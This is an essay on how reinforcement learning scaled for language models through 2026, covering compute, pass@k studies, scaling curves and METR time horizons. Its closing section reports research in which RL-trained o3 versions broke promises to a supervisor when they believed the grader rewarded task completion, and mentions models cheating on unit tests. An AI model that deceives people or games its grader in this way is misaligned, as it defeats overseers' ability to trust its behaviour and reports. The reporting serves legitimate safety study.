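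Model sizes in 2026 fit this prediction, although they are weak evidence about compute. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has just under 3 trillion parameters, compared with about 1 trillion for K2.5. Feng and Bertoncini work at Applied Compute, which offers further training on such models, and they had to redesign parts of their system to do RL on one this large. Musk posted on X that a new Grok base model with 1.5 trillion parameters had finished training and that RL would begin within days. He gave no compute figure for either stage.

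### The largest labs in 2026

None of these disclosures covers RL in a flagship model that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google released in 2026. OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 by November, but the version number does not show whether pretraining grew as Epoch AI predicted, or how RL compute compared with pretraining compute. The evidence that RL compute reached or passed pretraining compute comes from xAI's slide, a company that began with other developers' base models, and a rumour.

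Total budgets are easier to estimate than RL spending. In a November 2026 summary on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, Josh You put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. He estimated that this spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The summary does not separate RL from pretraining, or training from the cost of serving customers. But if Anthropic put only 1% of that quarter's spending into RL, it spent about $100 million on RL in three months, a hundred times the $1 million in Patel's question.

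## What the extra RL compute bought

Douglas also expected the extra RL compute to improve models a great deal, but the Tsinghua paper that Patel raised on the podcast gave a good reason to doubt that it would.

### The Tsinghua study

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL by giving them many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is very lenient because it counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance over k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 1% chance on one attempt becomes a 92% chance over 256.

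The RL-trained models did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them, in programming and visual reasoning as well as maths. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved around 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate on the training problems with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. RL had made the model more reliable overall, but the model could no longer solve some problems that it could solve before.

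Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and found that lucky guesses don't explain the result. For 24 of the 25 problems that the base model solved, at least one attempt reached the answer by a valid argument.

Douglas had objected that the paper was about Llama and Qwen models and that the researchers had probably used little RL compute. He was right about the models and almost certainly about the compute. In the paper's own training runs, each step used 128 problems with 8 attempts at each, and no attempt could exceed 8,192 tokens. A thousand such steps would generate at most 8.4 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

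The choice of benchmarks also made it hard to detect whether RL expanded the range of problems a model could solve. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) reports that many open base models can solve nearly every question on two popular maths benchmarks if they get 1,024 attempts, which leaves RL almost nothing to add. It offers a harder benchmark, including 41 problems that no base model solved in its tests. The models tested all had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

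Bricken gave a more practical answer in Patel's episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* He said that monkeys with typewriters will eventually produce Shakespeare, but real tasks allow so many possible actions that it matters a great deal whether a model focuses on the reasonable ones. On this view, a model that goes from solving a problem once in 256 attempts to solving it every time has gained something valuable, whether or not anyone calls it a new capability.

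### Longer RL

Nvidia's ProRL project tested whether a small model would keep improving with longer RL training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved at first, but *BroRL* (Liu, Lu et al., 2025) reports that it stopped improving after about 3,000 steps and then got worse at maths. When Liu, Lu and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512, the stalled model's scores began to rise again.

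Their explanation is that a small sample often misses rare correct answers. When the algorithm adjusts the probabilities of the sampled answers, it can lower the probabilities of correct answers outside the sample. A larger sample includes more of them. This may also partly explain why pass@256 fell in the Tsinghua experiment, although Yue and colleagues got only a slight improvement when they went from 8 attempts to 32. The Nvidia result shows that a stalled run may need a better method more than extra steps. It is weaker evidence on whether RL takes a model beyond its base model's abilities, because the gains that resumed were in ordinary scores.

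Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *IsoCompute Playbook* that the effect of extra RL compute depends on how hard the problems are for the base model. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours for RL on three small models. On problems that a model already solved 30–60% of the time, extra attempts during training mainly made it more consistent. On problems it solved at most once in 16 tries, extra attempts let it discover rare solutions and become able to solve more of the problems. But raising the number of attempts per problem from 512 to as many as 2,048 brought no further benefit with the same base model and problems.

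The best evidence for Douglas from 2026 is the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, which describes a commercial model from Cursor. On tasks held out from training, both the average score and the best-of-K score (the best result from several attempts) rose throughout RL. If RL had only narrowed the model's range, the best-of-K score should have stayed flat or fallen. Cursor was reporting on its own product, and compute was not the only difference from the Tsinghua experiments. Composer 2 also worked through long tasks with tools and never trained on the same problem twice. But Yue and colleagues had named more RL and multi-step interaction as possible remedies, and Cursor used both.

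The results of small RL runs still look much as they did in 2025. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before a short RL run and right afterwards. The base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Most of the benefit came from better formatting, as Douglas had suspected of early RL gains. Longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning.

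More compute also can't make up for a missing skill. *Select and Improve* (2026) used RL to train a model on chains of three to five algebra problems, where each answer feeds into the next. The model improved a lot if its earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but otherwise it didn't improve at all, even though it could do the individual steps. The Tsinghua finding therefore seems right about short RL runs, and Douglas seems right that it was a poor guide to long ones, provided the base model already has some of the skill being trained.

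### The scaling curve

Douglas had suggested scaling laws for RL as a problem for newcomers to work on. Five months later, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed one after more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They found that the pass rate R follows an S-curve as RL compute C increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

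R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and the exponent B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model has a starting pass rate of 0.20, a ceiling of 0.60 and a B of 1.

| RL compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | – |
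| 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

A lab in this position would gain a lot from each of two tenfold increases in RL compute, then get a disappointing gain from a third, which would also be by far the most expensive. We can therefore infer little about what a lab gained from a tenfold increase unless we also know where it was on the curve.

The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it closely predicted the second half. This result is useful, but it covers only one doubling of compute, and labs have been scaling RL by factors of ten.

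Different training methods had different ceilings. Using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer, for instance, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better in small runs fell behind at larger budgets, so small runs can mislead a lab that looks only at which method is ahead and not at the shape of the curve. These results are good support for Douglas's space-mission argument, since a lab that had spent a fortune on the wrong method in early 2025 might have hit a ceiling that a cheap fix would have raised.

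The ceiling applies to one base model, one method and one set of training data. Khatri and colleagues measured it on 1,000 maths problems held out from training, so it isn't a limit on RL in general. A new kind of task has its own curve, and in their experiments a larger base model reached a higher ceiling. Labs can therefore keep getting returns from RL by adding tasks and improving the base model. The curve doesn't show how much RL on one kind of task helps with another, and although AIME scores rose along with the training results, AIME is also a maths test.

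### Ord's objection and Epoch AI's reply

Toby Ord doubted that RL could keep delivering large gains. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he applied the argument about sparse rewards to long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had let o3 use about 16 million tokens on each task in one of its test suites, and Ord guessed that 1 million of these might be output. If such tasks were graded only once, as pass or fail at the end, training on them would give the model less than one bit of information per million tokens it generated. He estimated that most of pretraining gives about 3 bits per token.

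Ord cautioned that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that graders can raise the limit for RL by giving partial credit. He also noted that some bits are more useful than others, since it nearly always helps to know whether a program works but usually doesn't help to know the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. His argument explains well why RL on long tasks takes so much compute, but it can't be used to predict how much ability the compute will produce.

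In his other argument, Ord compared two charts of actual results that OpenAI had published with o1, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recounts. Increasing inference compute (the computation a trained model uses to answer) a hundredfold raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, it takes 10,000 times more RL compute to match 100 times more inference compute, so ten times more RL compute improves the score only as much as about three times more inference compute.

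This was still a good use of compute while RL was a tiny part of the training total, but once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord also argued that RL helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which takes more compute every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI agreed that much of the benefit comes through longer outputs but disagreed that the extra cost would last. It estimated that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a difficult maths benchmark, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, equivalent to about fivefold over a year. Epoch AI conceded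 that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

It also urged caution about the 10,000-fold figure, which relies on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when RL was such a small part of the budget. Better methods can also make the curve much steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method's curve was more than twice as steep as that of a common older method.

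The point about price is convincing for anyone who can wait a year. It is less convincing for a lab or customer that wants the best results now, because the price of the newest capability has barely begun to fall. Ord's exact exchange rate is probably too pessimistic for 2026 methods, but his observation that RL stopped being almost free once its compute rivalled that of pretraining doesn't depend on that rate.

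### A junior engineer's day

Douglas asked to be held to one forecast. He expected that sometime between the end of 2025 and May 2026, software agents would handle nearly a full day of a junior engineer's work, or about two hours of skilled work on their own.

The nearest thing to a test of the forecast is METR's 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts o3's horizon at about 110 minutes. OpenAI had released o3 the month before the podcast, so by this measure the weaker version of the forecast was nearly true when Douglas made it.

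The stronger version of Douglas's prediction had come true by March 2026, two months before his deadline. That month, Cotra, who works at METR, reported time horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January she had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but she now thought this was much too low.

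The 12-hour figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The rise from 110 minutes to 12 hours is harder to dismiss. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so progress in that range is easy to overstate, but this rise lies above that range.

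A bigger reservation is that an employee who failed at half their tasks wouldn't be doing a day's work in the usual sense. But Douglas didn't specify a success rate, and his forecast was right on METR's measure, with the best models well past it by November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

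### How widely the gains spread

Douglas's forecast that RL would soon generalise broadly is harder to judge. Nearly a year after o1 came out, Epoch AI compared reasoning models with similar models without reasoning training and found that only about 10% of benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. The gains were small in creative writing and in guessing where a photo was taken, and much larger in maths. Since most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, the comparison probably makes the gains look more general than they were.

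*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, included tasks that need more judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

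These are demanding tasks, and models that fail them may still have learned something from RL outside code and maths. But Douglas had said that generalisation would be "extremely obvious soon", and 18 months later it wasn't. The pattern is closer to what Ord expected, with great depth in the areas labs train on and less spillover elsewhere. It also fits Douglas's view that AI was more likely to do Nobel-winning science than to write a Pulitzer-winning novel, because more of the steps in science can be verified.

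Labs have also been adding RL tasks from many more fields, as xAI did for Grok 4. This makes models more broadly useful, but it isn't the kind of generalisation Douglas had in mind. To test for that generalisation, a lab would have to leave a whole field out of RL and see whether the model still improved at it.

### RL's share of the credit

Horizons grew while RL compute was growing, but many other things grew too. Epoch AI tried to separate some of the causes for the early reasoning models. It estimated that reasoning training and longer thinking together improved performance on three maths and science benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, with a plausible range from no gain to a hundredfold increase. Comparing versions of Claude Sonnet, it attributed roughly half of the effect to the training and half to the longer thinking. The reasoning models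 had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, so on Epoch's central estimate, the first round of RL improved performance much more than the same compute would have if spent on pretraining.

Later gains are harder to attribute to RL because labs were improving their base models too. In a small experiment, Cursor gave a Qwen model three different amounts of further pretraining on code, then put each version through identical RL. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards after RL. Some of the gains that seem to come from RL therefore come from pretraining, and comparing two released models can't separate the two effects.

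By 2026 AI systems were also speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study of Anthropic which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speed-up to RL, arguing that it made progress easier to achieve for a given amount of research effort.

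Early in 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace that Faisal relayed in November, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then. This doesn't show that RL was still giving the same returns, because faster research may have made up for a decline.

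### Learning to please the grader

Douglas had also mentioned that models trained with RL find ways to cheat on unit tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a more general version of this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asking whether RL teaches a model to do what its developers intend or whatever it thinks the grader will reward. The two are usually impossible to tell apart, because a good grader rewards what the developers intend.

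The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore separated them by fine-tuning two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

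The researchers compared versions of o3 saved at different points in a single RL run, which isolates the effect of additional RL better than any comparison between released models. The earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87% and 9%. More RL made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed would earn a reward. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to favor the grader over users or developers also rose during the run, though more on some tests than on others.

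These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released. Safety training may not fully solve the problem, because a model that optimizes only for the grader's score can learn to behave well wherever it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour. It will then score as highly as an honest model.
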